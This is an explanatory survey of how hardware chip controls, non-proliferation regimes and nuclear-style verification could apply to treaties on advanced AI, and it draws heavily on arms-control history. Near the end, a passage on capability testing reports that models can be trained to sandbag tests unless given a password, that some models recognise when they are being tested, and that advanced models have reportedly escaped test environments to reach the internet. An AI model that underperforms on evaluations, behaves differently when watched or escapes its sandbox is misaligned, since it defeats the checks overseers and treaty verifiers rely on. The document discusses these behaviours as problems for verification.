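# Hardware controls, limited proliferation and arms-control verification for advanced AI

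## What is being compared?

Hardware controls, limited proliferation and arms-control verification are three approaches by which states could restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Hardware controls apply to the specialised computer chips that AI needs. Governments can restrict who obtains them, or engineers can build in functions that report or limit what the chips do. Limited proliferation lets a few states develop advanced AI while keeping it from the rest. In arms-control verification, states that have agreed on a rule gather evidence on whether the others keep it. Each approach has a counterpart in the long effort to contain nuclear weapons, and scholars of AI governance often draw on that record as both a model and a warning.

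The approaches can overlap. A treaty can rely on chip controls, and a scheme for keeping AI within a few states can involve inspections. Some disagreement in this field arises because authors recommend the same tool for different purposes.

### How an AI model comes about

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to building an AI model. Data is the material the model learns from, such as text or images. Algorithms are the instructions that determine the model's structure and how it learns. Compute is the computing power that carries out those instructions, together with the hardware that supplies it. Of the three, only compute depends on a physical object that a government can count or withhold, which is why so much of the debate is about chips.

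Most current systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are useless at first. During a training run, the computer repeatedly feeds data through the network, measures how far the output is from what the designers want, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that size when Sastry and colleagues wrote a few months later. Frontier runs used thousands of AI chips (processors specialised for this work) for weeks at a time, according to Lamberth and Scharre's 2023 article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*.

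Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Running the finished model to get an answer or an action is called inference. A single inference costs very little compared with the training run. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) puts the figures at millions of dollars to train and perhaps a few cents per use. Inference still uses a lot of compute in total because popular services answer enormous numbers of requests, and Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute already went to inference.

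Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others lose control of their weights, as Meta did when someone leaked LLaMA's on an internet forum in 2023. A new holder can also adapt the model with a little further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that training is the best stage at which to control access through compute, and that controlling chips is much less effective once the weights are in circulation.

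### Limits on holders and limits on spread

Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as any agreement by which states govern the research, production, deployment or use of a weapon. This definition includes non-proliferation, but for AI it helps to separate the two. Arms control in the narrower sense limits what the holders of a technology may do with it. New START, for example, capped the number of strategic nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could deploy. Non-proliferation limits who acquires the technology. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023), the nuclear non-proliferation treaties commit all but ten of the world's states to not acquiring nuclear weapons.

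Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this distinction to AI by asking at what stage a rule intervenes. Verifiable limits apply to development. The leading states accept caps on what they build, and monitoring shows whether they comply. A non-proliferation regime lets a "club" of states develop the technology and tries to stop it from spreading to others. Under an international monopoly, only one body develops the most advanced AI. The nearest precedent for such a monopoly is the failed Acheson-Lilienthal proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

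The choice of rule determines whose facilities are inspected. A cap on training that binds the United States and China requires each to show the other some of what happens in its own data centres. A non-proliferation rule does not require this, and Emery-Xu and colleagues count the lighter monitoring in its favour. Their own model, NPT+, adds norms of use among the states that hold the technology and benefits for the states left out, because competition among the holders continues under a non-proliferation rule.

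Keeping a technology from others still requires some verification. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) promise not to develop them and submit to intrusive inspection. But a non-proliferation regime need not be a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a unilateral form, such as American control of chip exports, and an informal multilateral form, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their controls on exports of weapons and their precursors. An export control requires no promise from the excluded state and no access to its territory, but it also offers that state no benefit.

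Verification means gathering evidence on whether a state keeps an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, treats an agreement as verifiable to the extent that its members can tell whether the others comply, and notes that the agreement's political feasibility can depend on this. Verification is separate from enforcement, which is what members do after they find a violation.

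The word "verification" has recently come into use in export law too. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, use it to mean finding out, with high confidence, whether someone has broken US export controls. They divide the task into establishing where the chips are, who has them and what the owner does with them. A treaty inspector would want to know much the same, but with export controls, the country where the chips end up may never have agreed to the rule.

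### Who gets chips, and what chips may do

The literature discusses two kinds of hardware-based control, often under the same name. The first restricts access to chips. In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI and put strict controls on the machinery and software for making them. It updated the rules a year later. Related proposals include limits on chip production and registries that record who owns each chip and where it is. Access restrictions limit who can obtain chips, but on their own they don't limit what a permitted owner computes with them.

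The other kind, a hardware-enabled mechanism, is a function built into a chip, or attached to it, that reports or limits the chip's location or use. A chip might stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence, or its links to other chips might be too slow to form the large clusters needed for training. It might also produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, its software or the work it has done. These mechanisms are attractive for verification because, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, inspectors walking through a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

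The most ambitious version, still a proposal, is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe an extra processor on the device that could produce verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites an earlier study's assessment that hardware-enabled mechanisms are possible in principle but perhaps several years from deployment.

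These controls differ in how much cooperation they need from other countries. A government that dominates some step in chip-making can restrict exports by itself or with a few allies. But before a rival state relies on a monitoring function inside a chip, it will want to be sure that the designer hid no back door in it. Aarne and Petrie therefore spend a good part of their report on how states might come to trust such a device, for instance by designing it jointly or having each bloc supply an overlapping component.

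In practice the two can overlap, because a function on a chip can support a rule about who may possess it. For example, Avellar and Grunewald propose to confirm a chip's location by timing its responses to signals from trusted servers, using attestation functions that some chips already have.

### Hatz's review of the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, is the fullest survey of how scholars use the nuclear record. It reviews 43 works. Hatz searched Scopus, Web of Science, arXiv and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports. After reading titles, abstracts and introductions, she kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain, then followed their reference lists to find more. Her definition of the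 nuclear domain includes the technology and its regulation, deterrence theory and Cold War arms races.

She left out works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendation for AI. She also excluded arguments for extending existing agreements or law to cover particular applications, such as AI-enabled weapons.

Hatz sorts the 43 works into four problem areas:

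- **Early development of a transformative technology.** These authors study the years around the first atomic bomb, including the physicists' attempts at secrecy and the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities.
- **International security and strategy.** Here the borrowed ideas are deterrence, technology races and the control of key inputs.
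- **International institutions and agreements.** Much of this work asks whether AI needs its own version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** The models are nuclear power regulators, liability law and the reporting of accidents.

Verification is a dominant theme in the works on institutions and agreements. Several of these authors doubt that anyone could monitor AI the way inspectors monitor nuclear material, because AI is software, changes fast, has both civilian and military uses, and comes from many developers. Hatz connects this doubt to the growing interest in governing chips and in models such as NPT+. She writes that this shift reflects a recognition that "traditional institutions and verification approaches may simply not work for AI".

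That sentence is an interpretation of the literature. Hatz does not count how many authors changed their minds, or trace any one author's move from treaties to chips. Her selection may also have skewed her results slightly, because she excluded authors who want existing arms-control law to cover AI weapons, and they are likely to have some faith in the traditional tools. (She did include several proposals for new agreements on military AI.) Scholars also have reasons other than the difficulty of verification to focus on hardware. Sastry and colleagues start from the advantages of compute itself, a physical product with a concentrated supply chain, and would presumably have found it interesting even if software were easier to inspect. Elsewhere, Hatz says more cautiously that models with less intrusive monitoring arose "partly" in response to verification problems, and that weaker claim seems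 well supported.

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so different from nuclear technology that policy built on the analogy will lead people to expect too much control over the spread of models. Hatz accepts most of the differences but does not think they rule out the comparison. She argues that an analogy can supply concepts for describing a rivalry, or show which policies would fail, even if the two technologies are not much alike. It would be useful to know, for example, if an inspection regime that worked for uranium would not work for software. Her defence is persuasive as a case for learning from the nuclear record, but it gives less support for copying a nuclear institution, and she does not claim otherwise.

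### Chips instead of a treaty, or chips inside one

The researchers Hatz groups under input control disagree about what the controls are for. Emery-Xu and colleagues are drawn to non-proliferation partly because it spares the great powers intrusive inspection. "Chips for Peace", a framework by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz also reviews, would have a group of states regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and jointly restrict essential inputs to countries outside the group. Baker sees mechanisms on chips as a way to make treaties verifiable. He argues that, given enough preparation, they could reduce the difficulties of verification to a level that states managed in nuclear arms control. Hatz presents Baker's view as a counterpoint to the sceptics, but Baker is also part of the turn towards hardware.

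People who doubt traditional arms control also favor different alternatives. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) finds it ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. It proposes new models, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

Proposals at the other end call for strict treaties that would be unworkable without monitoring chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement that would cap the size of training runs in FLOP and verify the caps by tracking AI chips and checking what they are doing. Even export controls, which seem the clearest substitute for a treaty, can be part of one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About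 AI Development* (2025) includes an arrangement in which members keep a shared list of restricted countries and exports to those countries need a licence from an international authority. It also warns that such a scheme would be hard to protect against a member that later withdraws.

Both kinds of hardware control are common in such proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of measures for international AI agreements. According to its tables, seven include a registry of chip locations, four include on-chip verification mechanisms, and three include export controls on AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten chose proposals with detailed enforcement or verification measures, so the figures show which measures designers of agreements favor, but not the views of scholars in general.

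Koopmanschap and Barten also divide an agreement into rules, an institution that applies them, and technical mechanisms that check and enforce compliance. Chip controls are mechanisms, and a government can use them without an agreement, as the United States did in 2022. States can also conclude an agreement that has no such mechanisms, as they did with the ban on cluster munitions, which has no formal inspections. An author can therefore recommend "hardware controls" without taking a position on treaties.

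Avellar and Grunewald designed their methods to enforce American export law, and they suggest that the same methods could later help to monitor international agreements on AI. The US Bureau of Industry and Security could use a timing check to find out whether a customer has moved its chips abroad, and a treaty body could use the same check for the same purpose. The two uses would differ in whether the state under observation had consented to the check and whether it could observe the other states in return.

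## How does arms-control verification work, and what have great powers accepted?

Arms-control verification usually begins when a state declares to the other parties what it has and where. They check this declaration against evidence they gather themselves through satellites and other remote sensors, inspections, permanent site monitoring, and accounting of dangerous materials.

### Declarations, satellites and inspectors

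New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year, as the nuclear policy scholar Nicole Grajewski explains in *Nuclear breakdown* (2026). They also notified each other when they moved missiles between bases, and every missile carried its own identifying number. Even a false declaration gives the other side something definite to check. An inspector who finds a missile at a base declared to have none has found a violation without having to count the whole arsenal.

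States can check some declarations from a distance using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which are known as national technical means. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited Soviet and American defences against nuclear missiles, relied entirely on these for verification. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal things from them. In 1983 the United States spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not how many warheads are on the missile inside each one, so the first Soviet-American agreement on offensive weapons, also from 1972, capped launchers but not warheads.

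Counting anything smaller required inspectors on site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country's inspectors visited the other's bases to check the declared numbers and watched the missiles being destroyed, 2,692 in all by 1991.

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. To count warheads, inspectors arrived at short notice and named the base they wanted to see. Their hosts stopped moving missiles there and told them how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts exposed its front end so that the inspectors could count the objects on it. Covers hid the warheads' design. If the hosts said that an object wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could check with a radiation detector. Warheads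 in storage weren't counted, as TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) notes, although either side could load them onto missiles fairly quickly.

The INF Treaty also provided for continuous monitoring. The Soviet Union could keep making the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty didn't cover, but part of it looked much like the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived next to the assembly plant at Votkinsk and watched its gate around the clock. They could X-ray missile containers and measure any vehicle large enough to carry the banned missile. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a rocket-motor plant in Utah. The START I treaty of 1991 extended the American presence at Votkinsk until 2009, but New START did not continue it.

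### How often does the IAEA need to look?

The IAEA calls its system of accounting, monitoring and inspection "safeguards". The timetable depends on two estimates. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA uses these figures:

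| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

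Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* sets out the general rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The rule assumes that the violator already has secret facilities, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the device.

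Suppose a fuel plant holds 400 kg of plutonium oxide. A significant quantity is 2 per cent of that, and a prepared state could convert it in one to three weeks. If inspectors checked the stock once a year, a theft the day after their visit might stay hidden for twelve months. Monthly checks reduce the longest delay to about 30 days. But that is longer than the conversion time, so the inspectors could meet their goal and still find out after the state had made a bomb core.

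Inspectors have much more time to detect the diversion of low-enriched uranium, which is used in ordinary reactor fuel. At 4 per cent enrichment, 75 kg of uranium-235 is spread through 1,875 kg of uranium. The owner would have to enrich it much further to make a weapon, so an annual check may be enough. The agency can also accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

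At each check, inspectors start with the previous stock, add what the plant received, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with their own measurements. If the plant had 400 kg, received 100 and shipped 90, it should now have 410. A measurement of 407 leaves 3 kg unaccounted for, which might be a theft or a measurement error of less than 1 per cent. At a large plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent could mean an error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Partly for this reason, the IAEA also uses cameras and seals, which can reveal that someone has opened or moved a container even when the measurements are inconclusive.

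### What the inspectors missed

Material accounting works only on material that inspectors know about. In the 1980s, Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha, the complex they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the 1997 Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's assessment for 2024 covered 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only about declared material.

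Inspectors caught North Korea making a false declaration, but other states did not manage to enforce the rules. Samples the inspectors took in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites, eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American committee unanimously found "no prospect of security" in a system based on inspection and similar police methods, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. Besides technical problems, the committee expected national rivalry to undermine such a system and arguments over which nuclear activities were acceptable to doom it. It therefore proposed an international monopoly instead. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly since then, but states never relied on inspection alone. The United States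 and the Soviet Union also protected allies that stayed non-nuclear and put pressure on states that looked likely to defect.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification provisions. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators later drafted a verification protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would not detect cheating and would put commercial secrets and biodefence work at risk.

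The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stricter on paper. International inspectors verify the destruction of declared stockpiles and routinely visit chemical plants. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on the territory of another member, which has no right to refuse. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years in force. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some cheating. But even suspicious members had reasons to hold back, because an accusation harms diplomatic relations and an inspection that finds nothing helps to clear the accused. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction, but the convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017.

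### How much can a state afford to show?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections of suspicious events. Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also offered opportunities to spy. The two sides disagreed on other issues too, and the negotiations failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

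Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) offers a general explanation for failures like this one. Arming is expensive, and rivals could in principle save the money by negotiating the outcome they would reach by arming, but they very rarely do. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is the need for monitoring, which has to reveal enough of a state's arms to show that it is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information against it.

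The argument is that inspections must reveal enough for a rival to catch cheating in time, but not so much that the inspected state becomes vulnerable. If catching cheating requires more transparency than the inspected state can safely allow, no inspection regime will satisfy both sides, even if both would like the deal. Coe and Vaynman test the idea on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to fear inspections, as American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

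The thresholds depend on the technology. A long-range rocket has few uses, so a country can show one to inspectors without revealing much else. Ships have many uses, and an inspector who visits a shipyard to measure a battleship will also see whatever else is in the docks. Better sensors don't necessarily solve this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technologies such as small satellites and AI can make arms control easier to monitor but also make espionage more effective.

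Negotiators can sometimes design a way around the problem. The covers used in New START inspections let inspectors count warheads without learning how they were built, which reduced the security risk of an inspection without making the count less reliable. So I would not treat the two thresholds as fixed, though such devices work best when the rule concerns something simple, like a number.

The trade-off also varies with the state of relations. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. He may have had other motives, such as pressuring Washington over the war. But Russia thought it had more to fear from inspections than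 it did in 2010, even though they had not become more intrusive.

### Is there a precedent for limits on development?

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that there is no clear historical example of major powers accepting verified limits on the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. Small states have given up such technologies, but they could rely on a great power's protection. A great power has no comparable protector, and monitoring is itself a risk to its security. If this is right, a treaty capping the most advanced AI would require an unprecedented concession from the United States and China.

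They discuss three apparent exceptions. The first is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans development but has no verification. They argue that the nuclear powers could safely sign it because they had a superior weapon. This explanation seems clearly right.

They dismiss the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, for two good reasons: it limits deployment rather than development, and few people at the time thought such weapons would be effective. A third argument, that verification is simple because space is transparent, is weaker. Satellites are easy to track, but it is hard to tell from the ground whether one contains a nuclear warhead, and the treaty provides no inspections in orbit.

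Their account of the ABM Treaty is more open to challenge. They describe it as a limit on deploying a technology that would not have changed the strategic balance, and note that the United States withdrew once missile defence began to look viable. But Article V also banned the development and testing of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that this ban would begin when a prototype reached field testing. Laboratory work remained legal because the other side had little chance of seeing it. The two superpowers therefore accepted a limit on development, starting at the stage that their satellites and sensors could check.

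It is harder to say whether missile defence was a "powerful" technology. It didn't work well in 1972, and it still doesn't against a large attack. But the superpowers thought it mattered enough to negotiate over, and it seems a little unfair to judge its importance with decades of hindsight. If every technology that states agree to limit is later judged unimportant, the claim becomes very hard to disprove.

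Three other treaties are possible exceptions. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, the most powerful weapons of their time, but it had no inspections, and the navies put money into cruisers and other ships instead. The INF Treaty had excellent verification and banned the production and flight-testing of a class of missiles. Both sides could still reach many of the same targets with submarines, aircraft and longer-range missiles, so it doesn't meet the "no substitute" condition. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans development and subjects great powers to inspection. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it as a precedent for international verification in their classification of regimes, but leave it out of their discussion of exceptions. Great powers had nuclear and conventional alternatives to chemical weapons, so the convention probably doesn't refute their claim either.

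The nearest thing to a counterexample may be the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 not to test nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons. They ratified it in 1990, after adding a protocol that let each side measure large explosions at the other's test site. This was a verified limit on developing the most powerful weapon either side had, but it was easy to accept because both had already tested much larger bombs and more accurate missiles had reduced the need for them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force.

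The claim holds in its narrow form, but I think it is less informative than it first appears, because its conditions exclude nearly everything except nuclear weapons, and a single technology is a small sample. Emery-Xu and colleagues also go too far when they write that great powers have not submitted to processes as invasive as the IAEA's, since the Soviet Union let Americans live outside one of its missile factories. But great powers have not allowed inspectors to search freely for secret work on a weapon that could decide a war.

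Great powers have accepted verified caps on the *number* of nuclear weapons they deploy. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead added little to its security, and a concealed one posed little additional danger to the other side. This helps explain why these limits could tolerate some imperfection in monitoring. For a technology where the first violator might gain a decisive advantage, monitoring would need to detect cheating within the breakout time, which is the time between starting to cheat and gaining that advantage.

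### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Its verification had failed much earlier. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, according to TASS, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily closing its facilities to inspectors, and blamed sanctions and travel restrictions. When Putin suspended the treaty six months later, he promised that Russia would still respect its limits.

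Russia seems to have more or less kept that promise. A January 2026 State Department report estimated that it had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. American intelligence could evidently still judge Russian compliance to some extent without inspections, at least for a few years. Grajewski doubts that Russia can afford to mass-produce new strategic weapons, and expects it to put more warheads on its existing missiles instead. That may make compliance harder to judge, because inspectors could have counted those warheads but they would be very hard to count by satellite.

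The obstacles to replacing New START have been largely political. Putin offered in 2025 to observe the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer and said he wanted China in a new treaty. China refuses, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said extending New START would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He pointed to China's build-up and to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off helps explain why the inspections did not resume, but it explains less of the disagreement over which countries should be limited and which weapons should count.

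The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both sides had agreed on the need to start talks quickly (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, also rejected the idea of an informal extension. In late September he was still complaining that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Meanwhile, some American analysts were arguing for a larger arsenal. *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (Atlantic Council, 2026) recommends about 2,400 deployed warheads, well above the treaty's cap.

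On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In a possible sign of progress, Xi Jinping's own statement omitted China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

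## Where may traditional verification fail for AI?

Arms-control inspectors have mostly dealt with things they could count, weigh or X-ray. An agreement on AI might have to restrict what people do with a computer, and a computer looks much the same whatever it is doing. Critics also doubt that negotiators could define a dangerous model, that anyone could test for one reliably, or that the rules would keep up with the technology. Some of these problems are new, but others also arose with the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, and negotiators found partial solutions.

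### An inspector in a data centre

Suppose two rival states agree to ban using more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model, and to ban training models to break into computer systems. An inspector visits a data centre with 20,000 AI chips, which the operator says are training a model to help programmers. The inspector wants to know whether the chips are instead training a hacking model of the same size.

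Counting chips helps with checking the size limit. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the facility performs 8 × 10^18 a second, or about 7 × 10^23 a day, and would need roughly 145 days to reach the limit. If the inspector knows that the chips arrived 60 days ago, the facility can't have broken the limit by itself. But the operator could have started the run in another data centre and transferred the partly trained weights, so the inspector would also need to know about the other data centres.

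Counting doesn't help with the ban on hacking models. Both models would learn from large amounts of computer code, and the banned one might differ only in seeing more examples of attacks. The traditional methods would show the following:

| Method | Use in nuclear arms control | What it would show here |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Find silos, reactors and large radars | The building, its power supply and its cooling |
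| Declarations | List missiles and their locations | The number of chips, and what the operator claims to be training |
| Counting and serial numbers | Confirm the number of missiles | The number of chips, and so the most computing they could do |
| Monitoring the gate | Catches banned missiles leaving a factory | Chips going in and out, but a model can leave through a cable |
| Material accounting | Shows whether plutonium is missing | Electricity use, and so roughly how hard the chips worked |
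| Environmental sampling | Finds particles of enriched uranium | Nothing relevant |
| Seals and cameras | Show whether someone opened a container | Whether someone moved or rewired the chips |
| Human sources | Reveal secret sites | Possibly the purpose of the run, if an employee talks |

Only the human source could tell the two runs apart. The inspectors who X-rayed missile containers at Votkinsk had an easier task. *If you can't trust then verify* contrasts their task with verifying an agreement that would let each side use its racks of computers for some purposes but not others.

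The most distinctive problem in verifying AI agreements is the lack of a physical trace. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter unusual particles, and IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran. Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI, and notes that nuclear inspectors never had to catch a violation by examining software. Biological weapons are probably the closest precedent, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, but a laboratory can still identify the bacteria from a sample if the operator hasn't cleaned up thoroughly.

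To distinguish the two training runs, the inspector would need evidence about the code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore becomes severe. Cryptography may help. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. An operator could use them to show that its training data contained few examples of attacks. The inspector would still have to establish that the chips had trained on that data and had run nothing else.

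### Defining what the treaty bans

The category used in the example, "a model trained to break into computer systems", is unclear. The skill of finding flaws in software is just as useful to the people who fix them, and a model may acquire it by becoming better at programming. "Superintelligence" and "autonomous weapon" are vaguer still. Two governments could disagree in good faith about whether one of them had broken the rule, and more access would not settle the question.

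A limit in FLOP avoids this vagueness, but compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed limit gradually permits more capable models. Baker therefore suggests that negotiators would need a way to update the limit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem because many poisons have ordinary industrial uses. Chlorine, for example, is both a disinfectant and a weapon. The convention bans any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity suit that purpose. It also lists chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The Novichok nerve agents were added to the list only in 2020, two years after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, but the general rule already banned them as weapons.

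An AI treaty could use the same combination, with a broad ban in the text and a list of thresholds that a technical body revises. The list would be harder to maintain, however, because a molecule has a fixed structure, whereas a developer can change what a model does with a little further training or by connecting it to new software. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)", which was also true of them in nuclear treaties.

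### Can inspectors test for dangerous abilities?

New START could limit the number of deployed warheads because they posed broadly comparable threats. But one very capable AI model could be more dangerous than a thousand weak ones, and its owner can easily copy it, so capping the number of models a state has would make little sense.

A treaty could try to limit capability directly. Baker's example is a rule that training must stop if a model's offensive cyber abilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Inspectors might have the model try to break into practice networks and compare its number of successes with the agreed limit.

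A high score on an inspector's capability test would be fairly good evidence of a violation, provided the model hadn't seen the answers during training. A low score would be much weaker evidence of compliance. If a model succeeds at a task on 5 per cent of attempts, an inspector who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once. Better instructions, additional tools, more computing time or further training might also raise the success rate. The treaty would presumably be meant to limit what the model could do for a determined user, which a test under the inspector's conditions may underestimate.

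A developer might also cheat by training a model to underperform in tests. Researchers have trained language models to perform badly at a task unless the prompt contains a password. Developers have also found that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and such a model may behave differently during the test even if nobody planned it. Finally, the state might hand over a harmless model and keep the dangerous one. To rule that out, inspectors would need a way to link the file they tested to the training run they were checking.

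Testing a dangerous model can itself be hazardous. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear analogy, which Minval Politika carried in Russian, Panda and Christopher LaRoche mention reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

For now, a low test score is weak evidence that an AI developer is complying with a limit, because nobody has a theory good enough to estimate how far a model's score can fall short of its real ability. Nuclear test bans raised some of the same problems. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but seismologists understood the physics well enough to estimate how large this effect could be. Nuclear testing also shows that rivals can develop a shared way of measuring something they both have reason to hide. The United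 States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to estimate the size of each other's tests. In 1988 their scientists measured explosions together at the Nevada and Semipalatinsk test sites to compare methods, which helped the two governments agree on the verification protocol for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

### Declarations that spoil what they declare

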